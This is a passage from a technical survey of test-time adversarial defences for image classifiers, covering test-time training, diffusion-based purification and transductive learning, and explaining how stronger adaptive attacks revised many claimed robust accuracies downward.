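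Results on natural corruptions independently support the idea. *MT3* (2021) combines meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well, with a self-supervised task that compares altered copies of the same image. Its average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 6.6 points higher than test-time training's. However, alignment learned on training images may not carry over to new ones. This seems a serious worry under attack, because robust accuracy itself carries over badly.

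The choice of training perturbations also matters. In the objective above, the perturbation appears inside $\theta_e'$, so the attacker anticipates the adaptation. Computing perturbations against the unadapted weights would take less compute, but the network would then learn to align its gradients only for an attacker who ignores the adaptation. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reports a related failure in static networks with two heads. Adversarial training did much worse than the baseline when its perturbations maximised only the self-supervised loss, because the test attack targeted classification.

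Huang reported consistent gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes and few labelled examples. The gains held across different self-supervised tasks and under both white-box and black-box attacks. When he announced these results, Huang did not specify whether the white-box attacks differentiated through the fine-tuning, so the gains are weak evidence about an attacker who anticipates the adaptation. This omission matters because Croce and colleagues found that none of the adaptive defences they re-examined was significantly better than a static one.

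The same approach has since spread to vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) adapt the prompt at test time to make these models more robust. They argue that these models are at higher risk of attack because users choose from a few open-source ones. Tuning a prompt changes far fewer parameters than tuning a feature extractor, but the prompt still depends on the attacked image, so an evaluation has to differentiate through the tuning here too.

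### Adapting to attacks computed in advance

Some very large gains come from experiments in which the attacker finishes before the network starts adapting. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then kept the attacked images fixed and used various methods to adapt a 50-layer network to them. Without adaptation, the network's error was 93.07%.

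Their own method, TTAC++, adapts to many test images together. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class in the training data, which serves as the anchor for that class. It then groups the test images by predicted class, fits a Gaussian to the features of each group, and changes the network's weights to bring each group closer to its anchor. It also self-trains, using a confident prediction on a lightly altered copy of an image as the label for a heavily altered copy.

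The results depend strongly on what test data the method may use. In a one-pass test, the network has to classify each image as it arrives, without using later images. In a multi-pass test, it can train on the whole test set several times before it makes its predictions.

| Method | Passes | Training statistics | Error on frozen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 93.07% |
| Updating normalisation statistics | One | No | 81.15% |
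| Self-training alone | One | No | 40.26% |
| TTAC++ | One | No | 34.63% |
| TTAC++ | One | Yes | 26.26% |
| TTAC++ | Multiple | Yes | 12.55% |
| TTAC++ with an extra self-supervised task | Multiple | Yes | 11.90% |

An error of 11.90% means an accuracy of 88.1%, which is more than 14 points above the best network on RobustBench at the same budget and close to the estimated ceiling of 90%. It would be very surprising if a network without adversarial training had come this close to the optimum. More likely, accuracy was high because PGD found perturbations that fooled the original weights, and adaptation then changed those weights. In effect, this is a transfer attack from the original network to the adapted one.

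The frozen images are also easier for two other reasons. Su and colleagues attribute the success of self-training to its image alterations, which smooth out the adversarial noise. The perturbations also all come from one attack on one network, so they probably have a lot in common, and a method that adapts to thousands of them can treat them much like another kind of corruption.

An attacker who anticipates the adaptation can run it on a copy of the network and attack the result. This is particularly easy in the one-pass test, because TTAC++ classifies each image immediately and updates the weights only after a batch has accumulated. The weights are therefore fixed during classification, and an attacker who knows them can run ordinary PGD against the network. I expect this would remove most of the gain, because nothing in the adaptation trains the network to withstand new perturbations, and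 ordinarily trained networks have practically no robust accuracy at this budget.

Su found in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that tampering with the images a network adapts to is less dangerous than earlier work suggested when the attacker has realistic knowledge and access.

### Robust adaptation from a non-robust teacher

Adaptation can also aim to produce a robust network for later use, instead of defending one attacked input. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, start with an ordinarily trained network in a new environment, such as one where the camera is noisier. They have some unlabelled images from that environment, but no original training data and no robust network to copy.

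Their method makes two copies of the network. The teacher g only updates its normalisation statistics to suit the new images. The student f goes through 30 epochs of adversarial training, with the teacher's predictions in place of labels:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}D\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and β sets the weight on robustness. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on clean images. The second trains the student to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean version.

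Bianchettin and colleagues argue against the more obvious choice of adapting TRADES, whose robustness term compares the student with itself, $D(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta))$. They consider this unstable because the target is the student's own clean prediction, which changes as the student is updated. Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student matches the teacher on the clean image but predicts (0.2, 0.8) under attack. With β = 6, both versions of the loss are about 6.9. If the student instead predicts (0.5, 0.5) on every input, the self-comparing loss drops to 0.37, because its clean and attacked predictions are now identical. The teacher-based loss drops only to 2.6, so minimizing it still pushes the student strongly toward the right answer.

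The table gives clean and robust accuracy for β = 6. Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The strong corruption combines noise, blur and colour changes.

| Images for adaptation | Corruption | Teacher-based, clean / robust | Self-comparing, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | None | 88.2% / 46.4% | 79.1% / 45.5% |
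| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Strong | 64.2% / 33.2% | 56.6% / 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | None | 73.5% / 28.5% | 66.4% / 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | Strong | 42.7% / 16.3% | 32.0% / 2.7% |
| ImageNet, 25,000 | None | 64.1% / 33.9% | 64.0% / 29.6% |
| ImageNet, 25,000 | Strong | 53.8% / 24.4% | 47.7% / 22.5% |

The ImageNet rows are for a 50-layer convolutional network. On a vision transformer without corruption, the teacher-based loss gave higher clean accuracy (71.9% against 67.0%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (39.3% against 40.1%).

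Bianchettin and colleagues attribute the drop between 50,000 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to the shortage of data. But the teacher originally trained on clean, labeled versions of the 50,000 images, so its predictions on those clean versions are probably almost as good as the labels. The 5,000 images come from the test set and are new to the teacher. The comparison therefore changes the quality of the teacher's predictions as well as the number of images, and the rows with 5,000 images are closer to a real deployment.

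With those 5,000 images, the method even beat adversarial fine-tuning with true labels. Its robust accuracy without corruption was 32.3%, compared with 25.5% for the best of four supervised methods. Part of this lead comes from the choice of β. The teacher-based figures in this comparison match the results for β = 12, whereas supervised TRADES used β = 6. At β = 6, the teacher-based method reaches 28.5%, and under strong corruption its lead over the best supervised method shrinks to 0.1 points. Some of the remaining lead may come from the teacher's probabilities acting as soft labels, which Wei and colleagues found to weaken robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

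The evaluation avoids the problem with frozen attacks because the student no longer changes after the 30 epochs, and the attacker computes perturbations against its final weights. The attacks may still not have been strong enough, since Bianchettin and colleagues used PGD, another gradient-based attack and a random search, but not the full AutoAttack. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the images used for adaptation.

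Even taken at face value, the 46.4% on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 is about the same as the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieved in 2017 against a twenty-step attack. The method lets someone with only an ordinary network and unlabelled images gain robustness, but it does not bring that network closer to the optimum than adversarial training from scratch already could.

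## Correcting the input before classifying it

Purification leaves the network's weights unchanged and alters the image instead. Most purification methods look for a small correction c that lowers some auxiliary loss, and then classify the corrected image:

$$P(x)=x+\arg\min_{\|c\|\le\varepsilon_d}L_{\text{aux}}(x+c),\qquad \text{predicted label}=f(P(x)).$$

The limit $\varepsilon_d$ restricts the correction just as ε restricts the attack. As in test-time training, the auxiliary loss does not use the correct label. An attacker who knows the defence maximises $L(f(P(x+\delta)),y)$ over δ within the limit ε to look for a perturbation that still works after the correction.

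Unlike adversarial training, purification can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, and most purification methods do not assume that the attacker uses a particular norm.

### Minimising a self-supervised loss

An attack can disturb more than the predicted label. For example, the network may give different answers for two slightly altered copies of an attacked image. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) built a defence on this idea, one of nine that Croce and colleagues later re-evaluated. Its most successful version on CIFAR-10 minimises

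$$L_{\text{aux}}(x)=\|f(a_1(x))-f(a_2(x))\|_2,$$

where $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ are the altered copies. The defence takes five gradient steps on the image, repeats this for eleven values of $\varepsilon_d$, and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

If the network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on one copy and (0.4, 0.6) on the other, the loss is 0.71. A correction that changes these probabilities to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) lowers the loss to 0.14. But the loss is zero if both copies get (0.1, 0.9), even when the first class is correct. An attacker can therefore aim for an image on which the network is consistently wrong.

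Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) used a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar internal representations and different images have dissimilar ones. Their defence takes 40 gradient steps and requires other images for comparison, which the released code takes from the same test batch.

### Raising or lowering the network's confidence

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction that raises the network's confidence in its first prediction. After the network classifies the image as ŷ, the method takes two gradient steps on the image to lower the cross-entropy loss for ŷ. This is meant to counteract an attack, which is designed to lower the network's confidence in the correct label.

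With two classes, this correction cannot move the decision boundary. The first guess has a probability of at least ½, and the correction raises it, so the label never changes. Robust accuracy is therefore exactly the same with or without the correction. If the static network misclassifies an attacked image, the correction makes it more confident in the wrong answer. With more than two classes, a large step could in principle raise another class's probability more than ŷ's and change the label. Croce and colleagues observed such changes only rarely, and they disappeared with smaller steps.

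The correction does make the network harder to attack with gradients, because of the same rounding failure that Croce and Hein found in networks with very large scores. Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is then 0.12 in size. If the correction raises the lead to 22, the gradient shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

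Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) instead lowered the network's confidence in its first guess by changing the image to raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all the classes. They reasoned that a wrong guess is easier to change than a right one, because wrongly classified images have larger gradients. Unlike the correction of Alfarra and colleagues, their defence can change the predicted label, so it can correct a wrong answer but can also make a right one wrong.

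### Denoising with a generative model

The third approach in the re-evaluation relies on a model of what natural images look like. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) trained a network s to approximate the gradient of the log-density of images, called the score, which points from an unlikely image towards more likely ones. Their defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to the input and then takes ten steps

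$$x_i=x_{i-1}+\alpha_{i-1}\,s(x_{i-1}),$$

where the step size α adapts to the image. It does this ten times with different noise and averages the resulting class probabilities. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the steps to restore a natural image.

### Nine defences under stronger attacks

The other four defences in the study vary more. Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) trained a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, and corrected each input until that network classified it as clean. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did something similar with a single gradient step. Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) and Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) adapted the activations instead of the image. Kang and colleagues passed the features through a differential equation designed to settle near stable points. Chen, Li and Zhang added offsets to each layer's output to bring the activations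 closer to a lower-dimensional set of typical values.

The table gives Croce and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, except for Chen, Li and Zhang, where it is 2/255. The static column shows the same network's robust accuracy without the test-time step. The cost column shows inference time as a multiple of the static network's.

| Defence | Changes | Claimed | Re-measured | Static | Cost |
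|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Wu, Pan and colleagues | Input | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | Input | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Kang and colleagues | Activations | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hwang, Lee and Rhee | Input | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Yoon, Hwang and Lee | Input | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
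| Qian and colleagues | Input | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Chen, Li and Zhang | Activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi, Holtz and Mishne | Input | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The first five defences started from a robust static network and none improved on it, while four of the nine defences weakened it. In three of those four cases the differences are small. Several of these tests used 1,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, although comparing both systems on the same images makes the difference more precise. Wu, Pan and colleagues' defence lost 2 points on one of three static networks and made almost no difference on the other two. Hwang, Lee and Rhee's defence showed a clearer loss of 5.5 points, and a similar loss on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 18.2%.

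The re-measured figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. The adaptive systems are harder to attack than the static ones, so their true robust accuracy may be further below the figure in the table.

Only the denoising defence of Yoon, Hwang and Lee produced a substantial gain. It raised the robust accuracy of a network with no adversarial training from 0% to 33.7%, but required 176 times the computation of static inference. The result is still well below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' static network from 2017.

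### Why the original claims were too high

Many of the original evaluations used transfer attacks, which computed perturbations on the static network, without accounting for the correction, and then tested them on the full defence. Croce and colleagues measured 56.0% robust accuracy for Hwang, Lee and Rhee's defence under a transfer attack, but 43.8% when they attacked the defence directly.

Some of these transfer tests were even weaker because most of the images were not perturbed. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or if the network already misclassifies the image. Suppose a static network classifies 85 of 100 images correctly, and 54 of those remain correct under attack. AutoAttack then returns 69 images unchanged: the 54 on which the attack failed and the 15 that were already misclassified. Only 31 images are perturbed, and AutoAttack stops perturbing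 each one once the static network misclassifies it, so even a slight change to the image may undo the attack.

Kang and colleagues' defence had 60.9% accuracy on images transferred from AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred perturbations that maximised the loss on every image, including those that had not fooled the static network. Mao and colleagues' defence had 67.0% and 63.9% accuracy on the same two tests, and a direct attack lowered this to 58.4%.

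Other evaluations attacked the full defence, but with poor gradients. Yoon, Hwang and Lee replaced the gradient of their denoising steps with that of the identity function, although every step has a usable derivative. Attacking with the true gradient, averaged over 200 noise draws, reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

An approximation can be enough if it suits the defence. Chen, Li and Zhang argued that the gradient through their optimisation was too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence, which reached 34.5% in their version under the original type of attack. They then treated the optimised offsets as constants and computed the gradient only through the final classification, which reduced the accuracy to 9.5%. A stronger version of PGD with the same gradient reduced it to 5.6%. For Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence, they averaged the classifier's gradients over the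 intermediate images $x_0,\dots,x_T$ that the correction passes through:

$$g=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_{x_t}L(f(x_t),y).$$

This pushes the whole path towards a wrong label, so the correction has no safe image to stop at.

Randomness can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Wu, Pan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own defence, but it ignored the defence's random starting point instead of averaging over it. Fixing the random seed can show how much of the robustness comes from chance. Doing so lowered the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' defence by another 2 points, to 56.4%.

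The original papers contained warning signs. In Shi, Holtz and Mishne's evaluation, an attack with one gradient step often did more damage than PGD, which should be stronger. Hwang, Lee and Rhee's adaptive attack did no more damage than an attack that ignored the defence. Alfarra and colleagues reported that the static and adaptive networks both had 86.0% accuracy, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, under an attack that sees only the predicted label. A more efficient attack of the same kind lowered both to 66.6%, and perturbations transferred from the static network lowered both to 63.7%.

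Croce and colleagues recommend that evaluators test the defence on strong perturbations made for the static network and for other networks, including perturbations that failed to fool those networks. They also recommend black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, to check that the defence is more robust than the static network. Evaluators should then attack the full defence with PGD, try several gradient approximations where the true gradient fails, and average over any randomness. These steps do not replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

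They remain optimistic about adaptive defences and do not regard nine failures as evidence against the approach. They suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use more computation than the defender. However, a white-box attacker may need to find a perturbation only once, while the defender must run the correction on every image, attacked or not.

### Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

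Diffusion models offered a stronger way to denoise. Nie and colleagues introduced a defence of this kind, DiffPure, in 2022. It adds noise to the input up to a chosen level and then runs the diffusion model from that level back to zero. In simplified notation, the noisy image is $x_\sigma=x+\sigma z$, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and an ideal denoiser returns the average of all clean images that could have led to it:

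$$D(x_\sigma,\sigma)=x_\sigma+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of noisy images. The reverse process applies the denoiser repeatedly as the noise level falls.

If clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s in some direction, one application of the denoiser multiplies any deviation from the mean in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.03 in a direction where clean images hardly vary (s = 0.1), but only to 0.19 in one where they vary a lot (s = 1). The denoiser therefore removes changes that look unnatural and preserves those that resemble ordinary differences between images. An attacker who knows this can choose a perturbation that the denoiser preserves.

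More noise hides more perturbations but also destroys more of the image. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with data that cluster around −1 and 1. If a denoiser moves every noisy input to the nearer cluster, about 2% of inputs end up in the wrong one when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 16% when it is 1.

The noise also gives a provable guarantee, which holds for any denoiser and classifier. If the system returns the correct label for a clean image with probability p, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r cannot lower that probability below

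$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the probability of the correct label stays at or above 63% under an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, so a majority vote over many runs still returns that label. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, for which the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Against such attacks, the defence depends on the quality of the denoiser as well as the noise.

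### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Attacking a diffusion defence requires a gradient through the whole reverse process, which can have hundreds of steps. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every step and soon runs out of memory. The original evaluation of DiffPure therefore used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but gives only approximate gradients. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that using these gradients overstates robust accuracy. Lee and Kim proposed attacking a version of the reverse process with fewer, longer steps.

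Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient. They saved only the intermediate images and the noise draws, and recomputed one step at a time while working backwards. This roughly doubles computing time but keeps memory use constant. The table shows how DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack, with all results at ℓ∞ 8/255 and using the same type of classifier.

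| Attack | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, treating the purifier as the identity function | 86.08% | Du and colleagues |
| PGD variant with adjoint gradients | 70.64% | Original claim |
| AutoAttack | 63.06% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| PGD with gradients averaged over noise draws | 46.84% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| PGD variant with exact gradients, also averaged | 42.75% | Du and colleagues |

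These figures come from different samples of a few hundred images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop of nearly 28 points from the original claim is far larger than the sampling error. Nguyen and colleagues list an adversarially trained network with the same architecture at 66.01% under PGD. DiffPure seemed to outperform adversarial training in 2022 but now appears to be more than 20 points behind it. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a 50-layer classifier, Du and colleagues measured 22% instead of the claimed 40.93%, although they used only 100 images.

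An older defence, which purifies images with 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy-based model that assigns low energy to natural images, fared even worse. Its reported accuracy was 54.90%, but a version that Du and colleagues retrained with a smoother activation function scored only 6.08% against attacks using exact gradients. The retrained version still reached 49.8% under the older kind of attack, so the retraining does not explain the drop.

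Mishandling randomness can also make a defence look too weak. Suppose a purifier leads to the correct label in 90% of runs on an attacked image. If the attacker checks a new run after each of 100 steps and stops at the first mistake, the attack will almost certainly seem to succeed, even though the defence is usually right. The published accuracy of DiffPure under DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and classified each attacked image with 50 purification runs, the accuracy was 61.57%. They tested their own attack in the same way, so lucky runs do not explain the 42.75%.

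DiffPure is more robust to ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, against which Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 77.65%. This fits the guarantee above, since those perturbations are much shorter. Robust accuracy also depends on the purifier's training images. On CIFAR-10, it was only 7.65% with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, compared with 35.48% with a similar model trained on CIFAR-10. The defence would therefore probably weaken if the test images changed.

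DiffBreak, an attack designed by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), exploits the same dependence with smooth, low-frequency changes that stay close to natural image statistics. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report in *TARO* that it reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0%. This result is not comparable with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of using the usual budget, which limits the largest change to a colour value.

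### Newer purification methods

#### Stronger noise with a correction

NADD, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, uses more noise than DiffPure in both the forward and reverse diffusion processes. To keep the image recognisable, it pulls the result back towards the input at each denoising step. The purified image is meant to end up close enough to the input to keep its class, but far enough away to lose the perturbation.

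On CIFAR-10, NADD reached 71.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.38% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison. Under PGD with averaged gradients, NADD did worse than the trained network, at 59.52% compared with 66.01%. The PGD comparison is the relevant one because PGD was the stronger attack on NADD. NADD takes few enough steps that Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients, which makes their PGD result more credible than many earlier ones.

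NADD also has a reported record robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet, compared with at most 39.11% for the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison. But this was measured with AutoAttack, which overestimated NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 11 points. A similar error on ImageNet would eliminate NADD's lead.

#### Raising and then lowering entropy

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, observe that networks are often very confident about attacked images that they misclassify, meaning that the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is low. Their method, REAL, first changes the image to raise the entropy and then changes it again to lower it. In effect, it applies two opposite ideas in turn, that of Wu, Pan and colleagues and that of Alfarra and colleagues.

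Suppose a model assigns an attacked image the probabilities (0.05, 0.95) and the first class is correct. Raising the entropy moves them towards (0.5, 0.5). Lowering it again can lead to either class, so another signal has to favour the correct one. REAL uses an existing auxiliary loss, such as that of Shi, Holtz and Mishne. A clean image can also end up in the wrong class, so REAL is designed to detect clean images and leave them unchanged.

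Adding REAL to Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence raised the lowest accuracy over seven standard attacks from 51.02% to 58.29%. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 55.39%. Adding REAL also lowered clean accuracy from 84.07% to 78.82%. But Croce and colleagues had reduced the original 51.02% to 3.7%, so a gain over it is little evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

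The results with Yoon, Hwang and Lee's defence raise the same doubt. REAL raised the defence's lowest accuracy from 72.99% to 92.29%, which is above the estimated ceiling of 90% and within 0.3 points of the clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% for the defence without REAL, so the seven attacks were much too weak for this comparison. Ma and colleagues also ran separate adaptive attacks. One adds the auxiliary loss and the entropy to the attacker's objective, and another averages gradients over the intermediate images. The first worked only with certain settings, which they took as a sign of robustness, but an attacker can try many settings.

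#### Optimising the image with a diffusion model

Some recent defences optimise the image directly, and an ordinary programming default can ruin their evaluation. Suppose one purification step lowers a guidance loss G:

$$z'=z-\eta\,\nabla G(z),\qquad \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2G(z).$$

The derivative includes the curvature of G. By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient as a constant when it computes the attacker's gradient, which leaves only the identity matrix I. In one dimension, with a curvature of 5 and a step size of 0.3, the true derivative is 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, but the attacker computes +1 and moves the image in the wrong direction.

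Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a 2025 defence that purifies images using the vision-language model CLIP. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Restoring the missing derivative reduced both to 0.0%.

Their own method, TARO, denoises the image at two or more noise levels. High noise gives a smooth estimate $u_c$ that retains less of the attack, and low noise gives a more detailed estimate $u_f$. TARO moves the image towards

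$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c),$$

where γ controls how much detail returns. If the two estimates of a colour value are 0.40 and 0.50 and γ is 1.5, the target is 0.55. The image changes in many small steps, with new noise each time.

With an ordinarily trained classifier, the two-level version had a reported accuracy of 88.27% under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained network. However, that attack approximated the gradient with a single step of the purification process. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the full process, TARO's accuracy was 71.09%, 17 points lower. The test used only 128 images, so the sampling error is about 4 points.

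A hybrid version adds a model of what perturbations look like, trained on generated attacks. It reached 87.50% in the same 128-image test, which would put it almost 14 points above the best static network on RobustBench and close to the estimated ceiling. Such a large advance needs stronger evidence, because AutoAttack was clearly weaker than PGD with averaged gradients against both DiffPure and NADD, and Wesego and Rooshenas do not report PGD with gradients through the full process. An independent test using that form of PGD would show whether the hybrid's accuracy also has to be revised downward, as other defenses' accuracies have been.

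TARO also shows that purification depends more on the attack's norm than it seems to. The basic two-level version reached only 69.21% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the noise levels raised this to 88.99%, but made little difference against ℓ∞ attacks at the best setting of γ. A defender who does not know which attack to expect would have to choose one configuration for both.

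### The cost of purification

Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it takes to purify one ImageNet photograph on an H100 data-centre graphics processor. NADD takes 1.08 seconds and DiffPure takes 4.13. Lee and Kim's defence, which runs the diffusion process eight times, takes 46.98 seconds. On CIFAR-10, REAL raises the time per image for Shi, Holtz and Mishne's defence from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds. Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, so it adds no time at test time.

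The computation required also limits how well researchers can test these defences. An attack with 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step has to run the purifier forwards and backwards 2,000 times for every image. As a result, many of the results above come from a few hundred images or fewer, and evaluators have often settled for approximate gradients.

Correcting an image by compressing it takes much less computation than using a diffusion model. *Keep It Real* (2025) identifies heavy computation as a major drawback of diffusion defences, and compares them with compression methods that produce realistic images. Both approaches try to return an attacked image to the set of natural images.

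Simple compression offers little protection once the attacker expects it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but both drops are well outside the margins of error.

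## Adapting to a batch of test inputs

Many systems classify images in batches, so a defence can examine all the images in a batch before it labels any of them. Methods that learn from the inputs they have to label are called transductive learning. A batch gives the defender information about the data distribution and lets the defender choose a model after the attacker has committed to a whole set of inputs.

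In the earlier example with two possible class means, (2, 0) and (0, 2), each clean unlabelled input typically multiplies the odds of the right mean by about 10, so a handful of inputs is usually enough to identify it. An attacker can hide this information, but only by causing fewer errors. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.42, the attacker can centre the two classes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) whichever mean is right, so the batch contains no information about the mean. But the defender can then classify inputs by the sign of $x_1+x_2$ and mislabel only about 8% of them. If the attacker instead used the same budget to cause as many errors as possible, the defender would mislabel about 28% even if they knew the mean.

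### Who moves last

In the ordinary game, the defender fixes a model F, and the attacker then turns the test set V into an attacked set V′ within the budget. In the transductive game, the attacker commits to V′ first and the defender then chooses F. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, compared the two with the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'}\min_F L(F,V')\Big]\;\le\;\min_F\,\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_{V'}L(F,V')\Big],$$

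where L is the average loss on the attacked set. The left side is the transductive game. Moving second never hurts the defender, who can always ignore the batch and use the same model as before.

The advantage can be large. Suppose the defender has two models, the attacker has two attacks, and the robust accuracies are as follows.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 80% |

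If the defender moves first, accuracy is 40%, because the attacker can pick the attack that works best against the chosen model. Moving second raises accuracy to 80%, because the defender can pick the model that best resists the attack. The 80% figure assumes no attack harms both models. If an attack C held both to 45%, moving second would gain the defender only 5 points. Such an attack is plausible because perturbations often transfer between networks.

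The defender also has to recognise the attack without labels. The left side of the inequality lets the defender choose F using the correct labels of V′, and Chen and colleagues note that a flexible enough family of models then always reaches zero loss. A real defender has only the attacked inputs U′ and some adaptation rule Γ that turns them into a model. The attacker's problem is therefore

$$\max_{V'}L(\Gamma(U'),V').$$

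An attacker who knows Γ can run it in advance and look for a version of attack B that makes Γ select Model 1. If the attacker finds one, accuracy falls back to 40%.

Randomness can prevent this. If the defender picks a model by tossing a coin after the attacker has moved, the expected accuracy is 60% against either A or B. The coin toss uses no test data, so a randomised defence can gain accuracy without learning anything from the batch.

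For a single test input, the order in which the attacker and defender move matters only if the defender has a secret, because without one a deterministic adaptation rule is a fixed function of that input. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) describes the same equivalence. This equivalence casts doubt on a theorem of Chen and colleagues, who claim a large advantage from adapting to one input in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' method trains a rough linear classifier on part of the training data and sets the rest aside. When an attacked input x′ arrives, it builds two variants of the classifier, one that labels x′ positive by a wide margin and one that labels it negative. It keeps the variant that does better on the data set aside.

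This procedure is still a function from the training samples to a classifier, so the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues should apply to it. The proof assumes that the reserved data is independent of x′, but the attacker in this game knows the whole training set and can use it to choose x′. The theorem therefore seems to require that the attacker not know the reserved data. In that case, the defender's advantage comes from keeping that data secret rather than from moving second.

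### Adapting with and without the training data

Chen and colleagues also tested a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a method designed for test images that differ in style from the training images. DANN uses the labelled training images together with the unlabelled test batch. One part of the network learns to classify the training images, while another learns to predict from the internal features whether an image came from the training set or the test batch. The feature extractor is trained to make the two sets hard to distinguish, so the features of attacked images should resemble those of clean ones.

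Without adversarial training, DANN achieved 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with perturbations that PGD had computed for a static network. But Chen and colleagues found that test-time methods that do not return to the training data were vulnerable even to such transfer attacks. They cite Tent, which adjusts the network to make its predictions on the batch more confident, and the test-time training method of Sun and colleagues. DANN probably does better because labelled images give it a reliable reference, whereas Tent relies on predictions that the attack has already corrupted.

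A stronger attack reduced DANN's accuracy to 0.1%. DANN matches the two sets of features as a whole, so the features of attacked cat images can end up among those of dogs rather than cats.

### Stronger attacks on transductive defences

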